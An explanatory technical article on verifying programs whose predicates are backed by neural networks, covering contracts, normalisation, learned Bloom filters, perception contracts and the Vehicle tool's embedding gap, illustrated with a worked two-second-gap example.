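# Relying on a program predicate backed by a neural network: preconditions, input normalisation and failure modes

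## What does it mean for a predicate to hide a neural network?

A predicate is a function that returns true or false. Programs use predicates to choose between two courses of action, such as accepting or rejecting a password. The code that calls the predicate, known as the caller, takes one path on true and another on false, and nothing in the call shows how the predicate arrived at the answer. So a programmer can replace a hand-written rule inside a predicate with a neural network (a function whose behaviour comes from training on examples) without changing the caller. The result is a hybrid program, which combines ordinary code with a trained model. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) calls this a neuro-symbolic program. In differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix software and physics, "hybrid program" has a narrower meaning, a program that combines discrete steps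 with differential equations.

The arrangement is now common. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent programs where ordinary code calls a large language model, which is a neural network. At some of these places the model acts as a predicate, such as when it judges whether an action is allowed, where an older program would have used a hand-written policy check. Across all 496 places, 48% of the model outputs determined which code ran next or were run as code themselves, and 73% of those outputs never reached a person.

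### Preconditions and guarantees

Suppose a caller needs to know whether the number 5 is in a list. If the list is in ascending order, the caller can use binary search, which compares 5 with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats on what remains. A list of a million entries takes about twenty comparisons. The function guarantees that it returns true exactly when the element is in the list, provided the list is in ascending order. A condition that a call must meet for the guarantee to apply is called a precondition. A precondition and a guarantee stated together make a contract.

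The usual notation for contracts goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P {Q} R for a precondition P, a program Q and a description R of the result. Later authors mostly move the braces to the outside, and computer scientists call the whole expression a Hoare triple. For binary search it reads:

```
{ list is in ascending order }
r ← binary_search(list, x)
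{ r is true exactly when x is in list }
```

If the first line holds before the call, the last line holds when the call finishes. Hoare noted that the triple does not guarantee that the program finishes. This matters little for most neural networks, which contain no open-ended loops. The more important limitation is that the triple guarantees nothing about a call that breaks the precondition.

In practice such a call tends to produce a wrong answer that looks like any other. A programmer on the code-hosting site GitHub, non-descriptive (2024), in *Make clarifications for binary_search API*, described using the Rust language's binary search to look for 5 in the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The search failed because the middle element, 3, is less than 5, so it discarded the left half, where the 5 is. Rust labels the result "Err", but the program does not crash. Rust Magazine's *Optimize Binary Search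 of Rust* explains that this is the ordinary return value for "not found" and includes the position where the caller could insert the missing element. Rust's documentation warns that the result on an unsorted list is "unspecified and meaningless", but a caller can still break a contract when a convention is left unstated. The programmer complained that the list *was* sorted, only in descending order, and much of the discussion that followed was about what "sorted" means.

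The C++ version, *std::binary_search*, is a predicate in the strict sense because it returns only true or false. The *Algorithms library* chapter of the draft language standard lists the ordering of the elements as a precondition. According to cppreference's *std::binary_search* page, the behaviour is undefined if the ordering is wrong, which means that the language sets no limit on what may happen. Checking the order inside the function could mean reading all million entries, when the search itself needs only twenty comparisons. Whoever writes the calling code must therefore ensure that the elements are correctly ordered.

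Contracts also settle when one function may stand in for another. Hoare observed that a programmer can always replace a subroutine with a different one that satisfies the same contract, and a neural network may replace a hand-written predicate on the same terms. The trouble lies in showing that the network satisfies the contract. For language models Weng and colleagues are blunt about this: the guarantee never holds by construction, only where the surrounding program checks it. In their sample 82% of the calls had some check both before and after, yet only 5.3% met the whole contract that the job required. (An AI agent drew up those reference contracts from descriptions of each job, without access to the code, and human reviewers checked them, so the 5.3% depends on how much the reference contracts demand.)

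### Examples in place of a specification

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a graph whose nodes each perform a small operation. Typically a node multiplies the incoming numbers by constants, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function such as max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The smallest network in the book computes max(0, 2x + 1). Large networks have billions of constants. A training program sets the constants by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with labelled examples and adjusting the constants to shrink the error, so nobody writes the resulting rule by hand.

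Usually nobody has written down the intended rule either. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines a formal specification as a precise, mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. Tax software can have one. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) point out that a computed tax return is either right or wrong, and one wrong result for a valid input counts as a bug. They contrast this with a model that captions photographs. Human judges disagree about what makes a caption good, and developers use machine learning for the task because they have no specification, only pictures with human-written captions. Even when each answer is clearly right or wrong, developers expect a trained model to make some mistakes, and they measure how often it does.

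Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast can be overdone. Ordinary software seldom comes with a formal specification, and most library documentation is informal prose. But an engineer could in principle write the missing specification of the tax software once a dispute arose, whereas nobody could write one for the captions. It is still possible to specify part of a network's behaviour. Albarghouthi gives an example from a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which advises the action with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1500. This requirement is exact, but it doesn't cover most encounters.

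### The predicate safe_gap

The predicate safe_gap(d, v) judges whether the gap to the car ahead is safe. Here d is the distance in metres, from 0 to 200, and v is the speed in metres per second, from 0 to 40 (144 km/h). Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Stopping Distances* advises drivers on faster roads to leave a gap of at least two seconds. A car travelling at v metres per second covers 2v metres in that time, so safe_gap should return true exactly when d ≥ 2v.

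That is a complete specification, so a sensible programmer would write the comparison and skip the network. The example is unrealistic in that respect, but anyone can check its answers by hand. A realistic version would take a camera image instead of d, and nobody could write the rule for that.

Networks learn best from inputs of similar, modest size, so hybrid programs rescale the raw numbers first. This is normalisation. Here the program divides d by 200 and v by 40, and both results lie between 0 and 1. As a stand-in for a trained network, a single neuron computes a score from them, and the predicate returns true when

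2.5 · (d/200) − v/40 ≥ 0.

Since 2.5/200 is 1/80, the condition is d/80 ≥ v/40, which simplifies to d ≥ 2v. At 20 m/s the required gap is 40 m. A gap of 50 m gives a score of 2.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.125, so the predicate returns true, while a gap of 30 m gives 2.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.125, so it returns false.

A call has three steps:

```
def safe_gap(d, v):
    x1, x2 = d / 200, v / 40     # 1. normalise
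    score = 2.5 * x1 - x2        # 2. run the network
    return score >= 0            # 3. turn the score into true or false
```

Only the middle line comes from training. Daggitt and colleagues describe a hybrid program in general as an embedding function e that prepares the input, a network f, and an unembedding function u that turns the network's output into something the program can use. The whole predicate is then u(f(e(x))). They also distinguish two spaces that are easy to confuse. The problem space holds inputs in real-world units, such as 50 m and 20 m/s. The network input space holds what the network receives, here the unitless pair (0.25, 0.5).

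Training would rarely produce exactly 2.5. If it produced 2.6, the predicate would return true whenever d was at least about 1.92v, so at 20 m/s it would accept a gap of 39 m, which is one metre too short. A test on a few hundred random inputs could easily miss this.

### What the type leaves out

The predicate safe_gap takes two numbers and returns a truth value. A programmer who reads only this type signature will miss most of what the result depends on.

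Units are the simplest example. A caller that measures distance in feet passes 98 for a gap of 30 m. At 20 m/s the score is 2.5 × 0.49 − 0.5 = 0.725, so the predicate returns true although the gap is ten metres too short. A range check would not catch the error, because 98 is well within the permitted 0 to 200. Inputs must also stay within the permitted ranges. The one-neuron formula happens to stay correct at d = 300 because it is linear, but a larger network trained only on distances up to 200 m may not follow the rule beyond that. The program must also normalise with the same constants, 200 and 40, as the code that prepared the training data, or the network's inputs will describe a different road situation.

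The inputs must also resemble the training data. Suppose every training example came from a dry road. Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service advises at least doubling the gap in the wet, which at 20 m/s raises the minimum from 40 m to at least 80 m. A 50 m gap is therefore enough on a dry road but at least 30 m too short in the rain. safe_gap has no input that reflects rain, so it returns the same answer for both. This precondition is much harder to pin down than the order of a list, which a programmer can check exactly, if slowly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that in most cases no precise mathematical definition exists of the inputs a network will meet in operation. Without one, a programmer can't write an exact check. The common substitute is to draw a small region around each training example and take the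 union of the regions.

The last precondition is the model file itself. Retraining changes the constants while the function keeps its name and type, and Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) warn in *ScenicProver* that even small changes from training or fine-tuning can invalidate all earlier analysis of a system. Converting the file to another format also matters, because a verifier, a tool that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a given set, usually works on a copy in a standard exchange format. As Cordeiro and colleagues observe, the proof is then about the translated copy.

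### Three kinds of guarantee

Even when all the preconditions hold, "the predicate is reliable" can mean quite different things.

A universal guarantee covers every input in a stated set. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), meaning that for every input x, if the precondition P holds for x, then the property Q holds for the network's output. The algebra that turned the one-neuron score into d ≥ 2v proves such a guarantee for all distances and speeds. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, as d = 39 and v = 20 does for the network with 2.6 in place of 2.5. Using such a guarantee requires somebody to state P and Q exactly, which is often the hardest part of the work when the input is a camera image.

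A statistical guarantee attaches a probability to a population of inputs. Vin and colleagues give the example of an automatic emergency brake whose regulator requires the car to stay at least x metres from the one ahead in at least y% of cases, with confidence z. The percentage refers to the population of drives, and the confidence accounts for engineers testing only a sample. Other methods give the probability through prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers that contain the right one at a stated rate. Any such guarantee depends on the choice of population. If d and v are spread evenly over their ranges, d ≥ 2v holds for 80% of inputs, so a useless predicate that always returns true would be right 80% of the time, but it would always be wrong for drivers who follow too closely.

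A guarantee by design holds whatever the network returns, because the surrounding code rules out the bad outcome. If the caller accelerates only when safe_gap returns true and d is at least 10, the program never accelerates at a measured gap below 10 m. The 2026 paper *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applies the idea to text. A learned component chooses which terms to expand, while ordinary code checks that every insertion comes from a fixed dictionary and that the original words remain in their original order. The expansion may still be a poor choice, since the checks cover only what the code can express.

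The emergency brake in Vin and colleagues is a neater example. It estimates the distance to the car ahead as the median of readings from a radar, a laser, and a camera that uses a neural network. The manufacturers guarantee a bound on the radar's error if the car ahead is wide enough, and on the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the median must be close too. For example, if the true distance is 50 m, the radar reads 49.5 m and the laser reads 50.4 m, the median stays between those two readings whether the camera network returns 0 or 120 m. When either condition fails, this argument no longer holds, and Vin and colleagues test in simulation and settle for a statistical guarantee.

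## What must the network's answers satisfy for the calling program to be safe?

The median argument for the emergency brake requires no knowledge of the camera network. A program analyser, a tool that works out what a program can do without running it, can treat every network call the same way, by assuming that the call may return any value of the right type. For safe_gap, the analyser therefore follows both branches at every call, whatever d and v are.

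This analysis is sound, which means that it never declares a false property true. The network's real answer is always among the answers that the analyser considered, so a program that is safe for all of them is safe for the real one. The proof even survives retraining or a wrong normalisation constant. The trouble is that the analysis usually proves nothing. Take this caller:

```
if safe_gap(d, v):
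    accelerate()
else:
    brake()
```

The analyser must allow for safe_gap returning true at a gap of 3 m and a speed of 30 m/s, so it cannot rule out a crash. Adding a condition such as d ≥ 10 to the first branch only rules out acceleration at gaps below 10 m. Keeping the two-second gap at every speed would require the condition d ≥ 2v, which would make the network unnecessary. To prove more while still relying on the network, the analyser needs some guarantee about the network's answers, though often a weaker one than full accuracy.

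### One-sided guarantees and the word "not"

safe_gap can be wrong in two ways. It can return true when the gap is too short, or false when the gap is long enough. In the caller above, the first mistake may cause a crash, while the second makes the car brake when it could have accelerated. If needless braking is harmless, the caller needs only this:

safe_gap(d, v) = true ⇒ d ≥ 2v

The network with 2.6 in place of 2.5 breaks this one-sided guarantee because it accepts an unsafe gap of 39 m at 20 m/s. A network with 2.4 is about as inaccurate but satisfies the guarantee, because it returns true only when d is at least about 2.08v. At 20 m/s it rejects safe gaps between 40 and 41.7 m but never accepts an unsafe one.

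The programmer can also repair the 2.6 network without retraining it, by raising the minimum score for returning true from 0 to 0.04. At the boundary d = 2v the score is 2.6 · (2v/200) − v/40 = 0.001v, which is at most 0.04 for speeds up to 40 m/s. Any shorter gap at the same speed scores lower, so the predicate returns false. At 20 m/s the shortest accepted gap rises from 38.5 m to 41.5 m.

A predicate that always returns false also satisfies the one-sided guarantee, but the car would never accelerate. Usefulness therefore needs a separate measurement, such as how often the predicate returns true when the gap is safe.

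Now suppose that another part of the program makes emergency stops:

```
if not safe_gap(d, v):
    emergency_stop()
```

An unnecessary sudden stop can cause a collision from behind, so this caller needs the opposite guarantee, that safe_gap never returns false when d ≥ 2v. The 2.4 network is now unsafe, because it would stop a car travelling at 20 m/s with an adequate gap of 41 m. The 2.6 network with its original threshold is safe, since it returns false only when d is below about 1.92v. A predicate verified for one caller can therefore be unsafe in another that negates it, even if the predicate itself hasn't changed.

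A program that contains both callers needs both guarantees. Together they require the predicate to hold exactly when d ≥ 2v, which a trained network will rarely achieve. The program can instead use two thresholds on the same score. With the 2.6 network, it can accelerate when the score is 0.04 or above, stop when the score is below 0, and do neither in between.

### A predicate that needs no accuracy from its network

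A one-sided guarantee, which rules out one kind of error, can hold by design even if the network is poor. One example is the learned Bloom filter, a predicate that judges whether a key belongs to a stored set. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed it, and *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) worked out what it guarantees. Databases use such predicates to avoid pointless reads from slow storage. A wrong "true" (a false positive) wastes one read, but a wrong "false" (a false negative) makes the program overlook data that is there, so the caller needs a predicate without false negatives.

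An ordinary Bloom filter achieves this with an array of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions, each of which turns a key into a position in the array. To add a key, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look up a key, it checks whether all of those bits are 1. They always are for a stored key, but a key that was never stored can produce a false positive if other keys have set all of its bits.

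The learned version puts a network f in front. The network gives each key a score between 0 and 1, and keys that score at least a threshold τ count as members. When the program builds the filter, it runs the network on every stored key and puts the ones that score below τ into a small ordinary Bloom filter, the backup. A lookup is then:

```
def contains(key):
    return f(key) >= tau or backup.contains(key)
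```

If a stored key scores at least τ, the first test returns true. If it scores less, the program put it in the backup when it built the filter, and the second test returns true because the backup has no false negatives. The filter therefore returns true for every stored key, however inaccurate the network is, although a poor network makes the backup larger or false positives more frequent.

The false-positive rate does depend on the network. Let Fp be the share of absent keys that the network wrongly accepts, and Fb the share of absent keys that the backup wrongly accepts. An absent key gets past the network with probability Fp. Otherwise, with probability 1 − Fp, it goes to the backup, which accepts it with probability Fb. The total is

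Fp + (1 − Fp)Fb.

If both rates are 0.005, the total is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 = 0.009975, or about 1%. If the queries then change so that the network wrongly accepts a fifth of the absent keys, the total rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.204, about twenty times as high. The backup's rate stays the same because the queries are chosen independently of its hash functions. The database slows down but still finds everything it stored.

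Mitzenmacher gives an example in which the false-positive rate rises although the stored keys stay the same. Half of 1,000 stored keys lie between 1,000 and 2,000, the rest are scattered below a million, and the network accepts every number between 1,000 and 2,000. When the queries narrow from the whole range to numbers below 100,000, the overall false-positive rate rises from 0.0004 to 0.0022. (Counting the roughly 500 absent numbers in the accepted range suggests 0.001 and 0.0055 instead, but the ratio is the same.) A rate measured on test queries therefore predicts the later rate well only if later queries come from the same population.

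Mitzenmacher's remedy is to put a second ordinary filter in front of the network. If this filter wrongly passes 5% of absent keys, the shifted false-positive rate falls from 0.204 to about 0.01, and it cannot exceed 5% however badly the network performs.

The proof that there are no false negatives assumes that the network gives a stored key the same score when the program builds the backup and when it looks the key up. Mitzenmacher's definition uses the same function f both times and does not cover the case where the scores differ. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a stored key scores 0.5001 when the program builds the filter, so the program leaves it out of the backup. If a retrained network, a different normalisation constant or different rounding on another processor later yields 0.4999, both tests fail and the program wrongly reports that the key is absent. Whoever replaces the network must therefore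 rebuild the backup, which requires the original keys.

Safety also depends on when the program consults the backup. *Learned LSM-trees* (2025), an experiment with these filters in database storage, describes the program as consulting it when the classifier *accepts* a key. The backup would then catch false positives, but the program would miss any stored key that the network rejects.

### Analysing the program and the network together

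Most programs have no backup that can repair the network's harmful mistakes, so their safety depends on what the network returns. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) combine a program analyser with a network analyser, an approach they call neuro-aware program analysis. Neither analyser can prove much alone, because the program analyser has to assume that the network could return any answer, and the network analyser has to assume that the network could receive any input, including inputs that the program never passes.

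Both analysers run the code on sets of values instead of single values. Suppose a program calls safe_gap only when d is at least 100 and v is at most 30. The program analyser works forward to the call, infers that d lies between 100 and 200 and v between 0 and 30, and passes these ranges to the network analyser. After normalisation, d lies between 0.5 and 1 and v between 0 and 0.75, so the score lies between 2.5 × 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.5 and 2.5 × 1 − 0 = 2.5. The network analyser returns this range, and the program analyser concludes that the predicate always returns true at this call and the false branch never runs. In a loop, each answer affects the distance and speed at the next call, so the analysers repeat the exchange until the ranges stop changing.

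The exchange is sound as long as each analyser's sets include everything that can happen, even if they also include things that cannot. In one example from Christakis and colleagues, a network that chooses among moves 0 to 7 can only return 1 or 7. A program analyser that can represent only unbroken ranges has to record "1 to 7", which adds five moves the network never makes, and the proof may fail because of one of them. The researchers therefore used a representation that allows several separate ranges.

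The evaluation used 26 variants of Racetrack, a benchmark in which a vehicle must cross a grid to a goal without hitting an obstacle. About 400 lines of C code move the vehicle, and a four-layer network with 14 inputs chooses its acceleration. The variants differ in the map, the quality of the training and the amount of random disturbance. In some, the program also looks a few moves ahead and reverses an acceleration that would lead to a crash. For each starting position, the analysis tries to prove that the vehicle reaches the goal within 50 moves, or at least that it does not crash.

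On nine of the variants, covering three maps and three levels of disturbance, the team also ran the cautious analysis that lets the network answer anything. It proved no starting position safe from a crash, even with the most precise settings of the program analyser. The combined analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from the vast majority of positions. At the mildest level of disturbance, it proved this for 216, 455 and 499 positions on the three maps, taking an average of 12 to 19 minutes per position. Where the proof fails, the vehicle may still be safe, since the sets may have been too coarse.

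Worse networks gave fewer proofs that the vehicle reaches the goal. But on one map, a poorly trained network gave more proofs of crash avoidance than a moderately trained one. Christakis and colleagues suspect that training penalised crashes more than getting stuck, so that a network early in training mainly avoids crashes. This resembles the predicate that always returns false, in that the vehicle is safe but goes nowhere.

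### Deriving the requirement from the program

Neuro-aware analysis needs a finished network that is small enough to analyse. A programmer who has no network yet, or whose network reads camera images, can instead start from the rest of the program and ask which answers it can handle.

A requirement on the network's answers that ignores its inputs is often too weak. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) shows this with a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and then return to 0. A network receives the current count. A negative answer adds 1 to the count, and any other answer resets it to 0. Suppose the network returns −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3. The counter works, but the strongest requirement on the answers alone is that each is −1 or 1, which would also allow −1 at 3 and take the counter to 4. The requirement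 has to tie the answer to the input, as the guarantee for safe_gap ties "true" to d ≥ 2v.

Zhou and Tripakis use such a requirement to split a safety proof in two. A network verifier checks that the network meets the requirement, and a general-purpose solver checks that the program stays safe whenever the requirement holds. Someone must first supply an invariant, a condition that should hold at the start and after every step. Their tool then finds the requirement by computing bounds on the network's answers and dividing the program's states into smaller groups wherever the bounds are too loose. The tool took seconds on networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons. Checking the program and network together timed out after an hour on every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons.

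*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the requirement without using any network. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees it points away from it. A controller then goes straight, turns left or turns right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

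The algorithm works on a model with finitely many states, so the team divided distances and angles into intervals. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and add an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Mark as an error every state from which the aircraft can reach the error state before the network gives another answer.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of answers can lead to. If one of them is an error, the merged state is an error too.
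4. Add a state that permits everything, for sequences that can never occur in this program.
5. Delete the error state. The sequences of answers that remain possible are the permitted ones.

The result is the weakest assumption. If the assumption can refer to both the aircraft's true position and the network's estimates, this program is safe exactly when the network satisfies it, so it excludes only unsafe networks. It is also much weaker than requiring the network to be accurate. For example, when the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centre line and points more than about 12 degrees to the right, the assumption allows the network to report the correct intervals or either of two wrong combinations, because all three make the controller turn left.

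The program has no access to the true position during operation, so it uses a network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore built a second version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. This version can serve as a runtime monitor, which is code that checks during operation whether a condition still holds. With three intervals for distance, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 intervals, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model, and the computation took 82 seconds.

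The monitor's weakness is that it must reject every sequence of estimates that could be dangerous for some true position, even if the aircraft is fine. To find out how often this would happen, the team measured the errors of two versions of the network on 11,108 images and calculated the probability that a run violates the assumption. This probability tends towards 1 as the run gets longer for both versions, though much more slowly for the more accurate one. This is expected whenever each step carries some risk. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, a run of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one. A violation makes the monitor abort the run and doesn't mean that the aircraft has left the taxiway, but a taxiing system that nearly always aborts eventually is of limited use.

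### Perception contracts

Because Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the assumption without looking at the network, a fairly good network may still violate it. A perception contract instead takes the network's measured errors into account. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates. M must meet two conditions. Conformance means the network's estimate lies in M(x) for every state and every environment in a stated range. Correctness means the system meets its safety requirement whichever member of M(x) the estimate is. If both hold, and the stated range includes every state the system can reach, the real system is safe.

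Suppose a camera network estimates the distance that the program passes to safe_gap, and the network conforms to its contract if the estimate is never more than 2 m off in either direction. The program can still be incorrect even if the network conforms, because at 20 m/s safe_gap returns "true" for an estimate of 40 m when the true gap may be only 38 m. If the program subtracts 2 m from the estimate before the call, "true" again implies d ≥ 2v. A contract that allows an error of 10 m is easier for the network to meet, but the program must then subtract 10 m and will reject many safe gaps. M(x) must therefore be large enough for the network to conform, but small enough for the program to be both correct and useful.

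Correctness concerns only the program and the physics, and an analyser can prove it. Nobody can prove conformance for a network that reads camera images, because its possible inputs have no exact definition. Li and colleagues estimate it from data instead. They sample states and lighting conditions, run the network, and make M(x) just large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. If a share p̂ of n samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

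p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For a margin of one percentage point and a confidence of 99.9%, this requires about 34,500 samples.

The first case is an aircraft that lands by camera. The algorithm fits a contract and computes where the aircraft could go under it. If part of that region lies outside the safe corridor, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes some lighting conditions and tries again. After 12 rounds it had a contract it could prove correct and a list of acceptable lighting conditions. The list amounts to a precondition for using the network. Surprisingly, it excluded some conditions with nearly normal brightness, because glare at certain sun positions hid the runway markings from the network.

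The final contract contained 92.4% of 40,000 sampled estimates. The formula strictly applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but these samples were used to shape the contract, so fresh data are better evidence. In 30 new simulated landings, 98.6% of the estimates satisfied the contract. About 14 estimates per landing still fell outside it, and the safety theorem holds only if none do. All 30 landings met the safety requirement, although one left the region that the analysis had computed. Under the excluded lighting conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed.

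In the second case, a drone that flies through a series of gates, conformance was only 72.4%. The drone nevertheless met the requirement in all 20 simulations under the accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 outside them. The contracts clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, but the proof covers an idealised network that always conforms. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the measured percentages apply only to the mix of states and lighting they sampled. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a related tool, the inverse perception contract, which maps an estimate to a set that probably contains the true value, so that a controller can allow for the error during operation.

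### Reusing a proof about a controller

Engineers have already proved many controllers safe with differential dynamic logic, and these proofs often cover a range of permitted actions instead of one fixed rule. For a car that follows another, such a proof might cover a controller that can brake fully at any time but can choose other accelerations only when the gap and the relative speed satisfy certain inequalities. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes how to turn such a proof into a requirement for a network.

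An existing tool first extracts from the proof a formula that states which actions are permitted in which situations. The proof also contains an invariant, which describes the situations that can arise as long as the controller takes only permitted actions. The network must choose a permitted action in every situation that satisfies the invariant. If a sound verifier confirms this, the original proof carries over to the network, however long the system runs. The proof's assumptions carry over too, including, in the cruise-control example, that the car ahead drives at constant speed.

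The inequalities usually involve products such as the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that can check the nonlinear ones. Within five minutes, it either completed the proof for the cruise-control networks or listed every region where they failed. They also checked eight networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft, one for each possible previous instruction to the pilot. When the other aircraft was in level flight, two networks were safe and six were not. In one failure, the network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

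## How is a requirement in real-world units turned into one the network can be checked against?

The requirement on safe_gap, that it returns true only when d ≥ 2v, is about metres and metres per second. The network inside the predicate receives neither. Its inputs are x1 = d/200 and x2 = v/40, and a verifier works only on the network, so somebody has to restate the requirement in terms of x1 and x2. Because d = 200·x1 and v = 40·x2, the condition d ≥ 2v becomes 200·x1 ≥ 80·x2, which simplifies to

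x1 ≥ 0.4 · x2.

The verifier can then check that the score stays below 0 whenever this condition fails. The restated condition is correct, but few readers would recognise the two-second rule in the number 0.4, and the condition becomes wrong if anyone changes the 200 or the 40.

### The embedding gap

Daggitt and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical way to link proofs about a network to proofs about the program around it. Two kinds of proof tool each handle only part of the link. An interactive theorem prover checks a proof that a person builds step by step. It can express almost any program but works poorly on large networks. The largest network that anyone has verified entirely inside such a tool had a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers handle up to millions of neurons, but they can check only simple conditions on the network's numerical inputs and outputs.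 They can't analyse arbitrary code that prepares those inputs.

Inputs that aren't really numbers also cause trouble. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the program encodes as 0.0 or 1.0. The exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but every such "or" sharply increases the computation needed for verification, and twenty yes/no inputs have about a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. This is sound because it includes both valid values, but it also includes meaningless values such as 0.97, so the proof may fail because of an input that can never occur.

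Developers often write the same requirement three times, for the training code, the verifier and the theorem prover, and trust that the versions agree.

### Three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues split the whole proof into three lemmas. Let s be the program without its predicate, so that s(h) is the program with h in the predicate's place. As before, e normalises the input, f is the trained network, u turns its output into an answer, and u∘f∘e means applying e, then f, then u. There are three requirements:

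- Ψ is the requirement on the whole program, for example that the car never accelerates when the gap is shorter than two seconds.
- Φ is the requirement on the predicate in real-world units. For safe_gap it is that "true" implies d ≥ 2v.
- Ξ is the requirement on the network in its own units. For safe_gap it is that a score of 0 or more implies x1 ≥ 0.4·x2.

The lemmas are:

1. ∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)). The program is safe with any predicate that satisfies Φ.
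2. ∀g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e). Any network that satisfies Ξ becomes a predicate that satisfies Φ once the program adds the normalisation and the final step.
3. Ξ(f). The trained network satisfies Ξ.

Lemma 3 supplies the condition Lemma 2 needs, and Lemma 2 supplies the condition Lemma 1 needs, so together they prove Ψ(s(u∘f∘e)), meaning that the actual program is safe. Only Lemma 3 mentions the trained network, so after retraining, a developer has to prove it again but can keep the other two.

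Theorem provers work well for Lemma 1 and network verifiers for Lemma 3, but the embedding gap is at Lemma 2. Daggitt and colleagues built a tool called Vehicle to close this gap. The developer writes Φ and e in real-world units, and Vehicle derives Ξ from them.

### A car in a crosswind

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide, so its position must stay between −3 and 3 m from the centre. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and its speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the position with an error of at most 0.25 m. A small network receives the current and the previous reading and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The team proved in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, that the car never leaves the road if the network satisfies this requirement:

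if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25, then |y + 2x − p| < 1.25,

where x is the current reading, p the previous one and y the network's output. The 3.25 is the edge of the road plus the sensor error. The 1.25 looks arbitrary, but it follows from the way the car moves. In each step the position changes by the velocity plus the wind. If the car moved from a to b in the last step, it would move by b − a again if nothing changed. The network adds y, and the wind adds a change w of at most 1, so the next position is

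b + (b − a) + y + w = 2b − a + y + w.

The program has only the readings x and p, each within 0.25 m of b and a. Replacing 2b − a with 2x − p therefore adds an error of at most 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m. The next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, so the car is still on the road. This argument is the core of Lemma 1.

The network was trained on readings between −4 and 4 m, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1 with the formula (x + 4)/8. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 m become 0.75/8 = 0.09375 and 7.25/8 = 0.90625. To translate the rest of the requirement, Vehicle solves for the readings in metres and substitutes the result. If x0 and x1 are now the normalised current and previous readings, then x = 8·x0 − 4 and p = 8·x1 − 4, so

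2x − p = 16·x0 − 8 − 8·x1 + 4 = 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4.

The requirement −1.25 < y + 2x − p < 1.25 becomes −1.25 < y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4 < 1.25. Adding 4 throughout gives

2.75 < 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y < 5.25.

A verifier looks for counterexamples, so Vehicle sends it the opposite of the requirement. The sum can be too small or too large, which makes two queries. Both limit x0 and x1 to between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

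```
query 1:   16 x0 - 8 x1 + y <=  2.75
query 2:  -16 x0 + 8 x1 - y <= -5.25
```

The second query is the condition "at least 5.25" with all signs reversed. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the requirement. If the verifier finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres, so an engineer can understand it without knowing anything about the network. For example, x0 = x1 = 0.5 with an output of 1.3 solves the second query, since 8 − 4 + 1.3 = 5.3. In real-world terms, both readings put the car in the middle of the road, and the network changes its velocity by 1.3 when the change must stay below 1.25.

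Daggitt and colleagues believe their proof about the car is the first complete proof about a hybrid program that combines a network verifier with an interactive theorem prover, although the car is, as they say, a toy scenario. They also proved in Agda that Vehicle's translation into queries is correct, but they haven't yet proved this for the part that exports results to the theorem prover.

### A wrong constant in the specification

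Vehicle derives Ξ from the normalisation function in the specification. The running program has its own copy of that function, and the proof doesn't establish that the two match.

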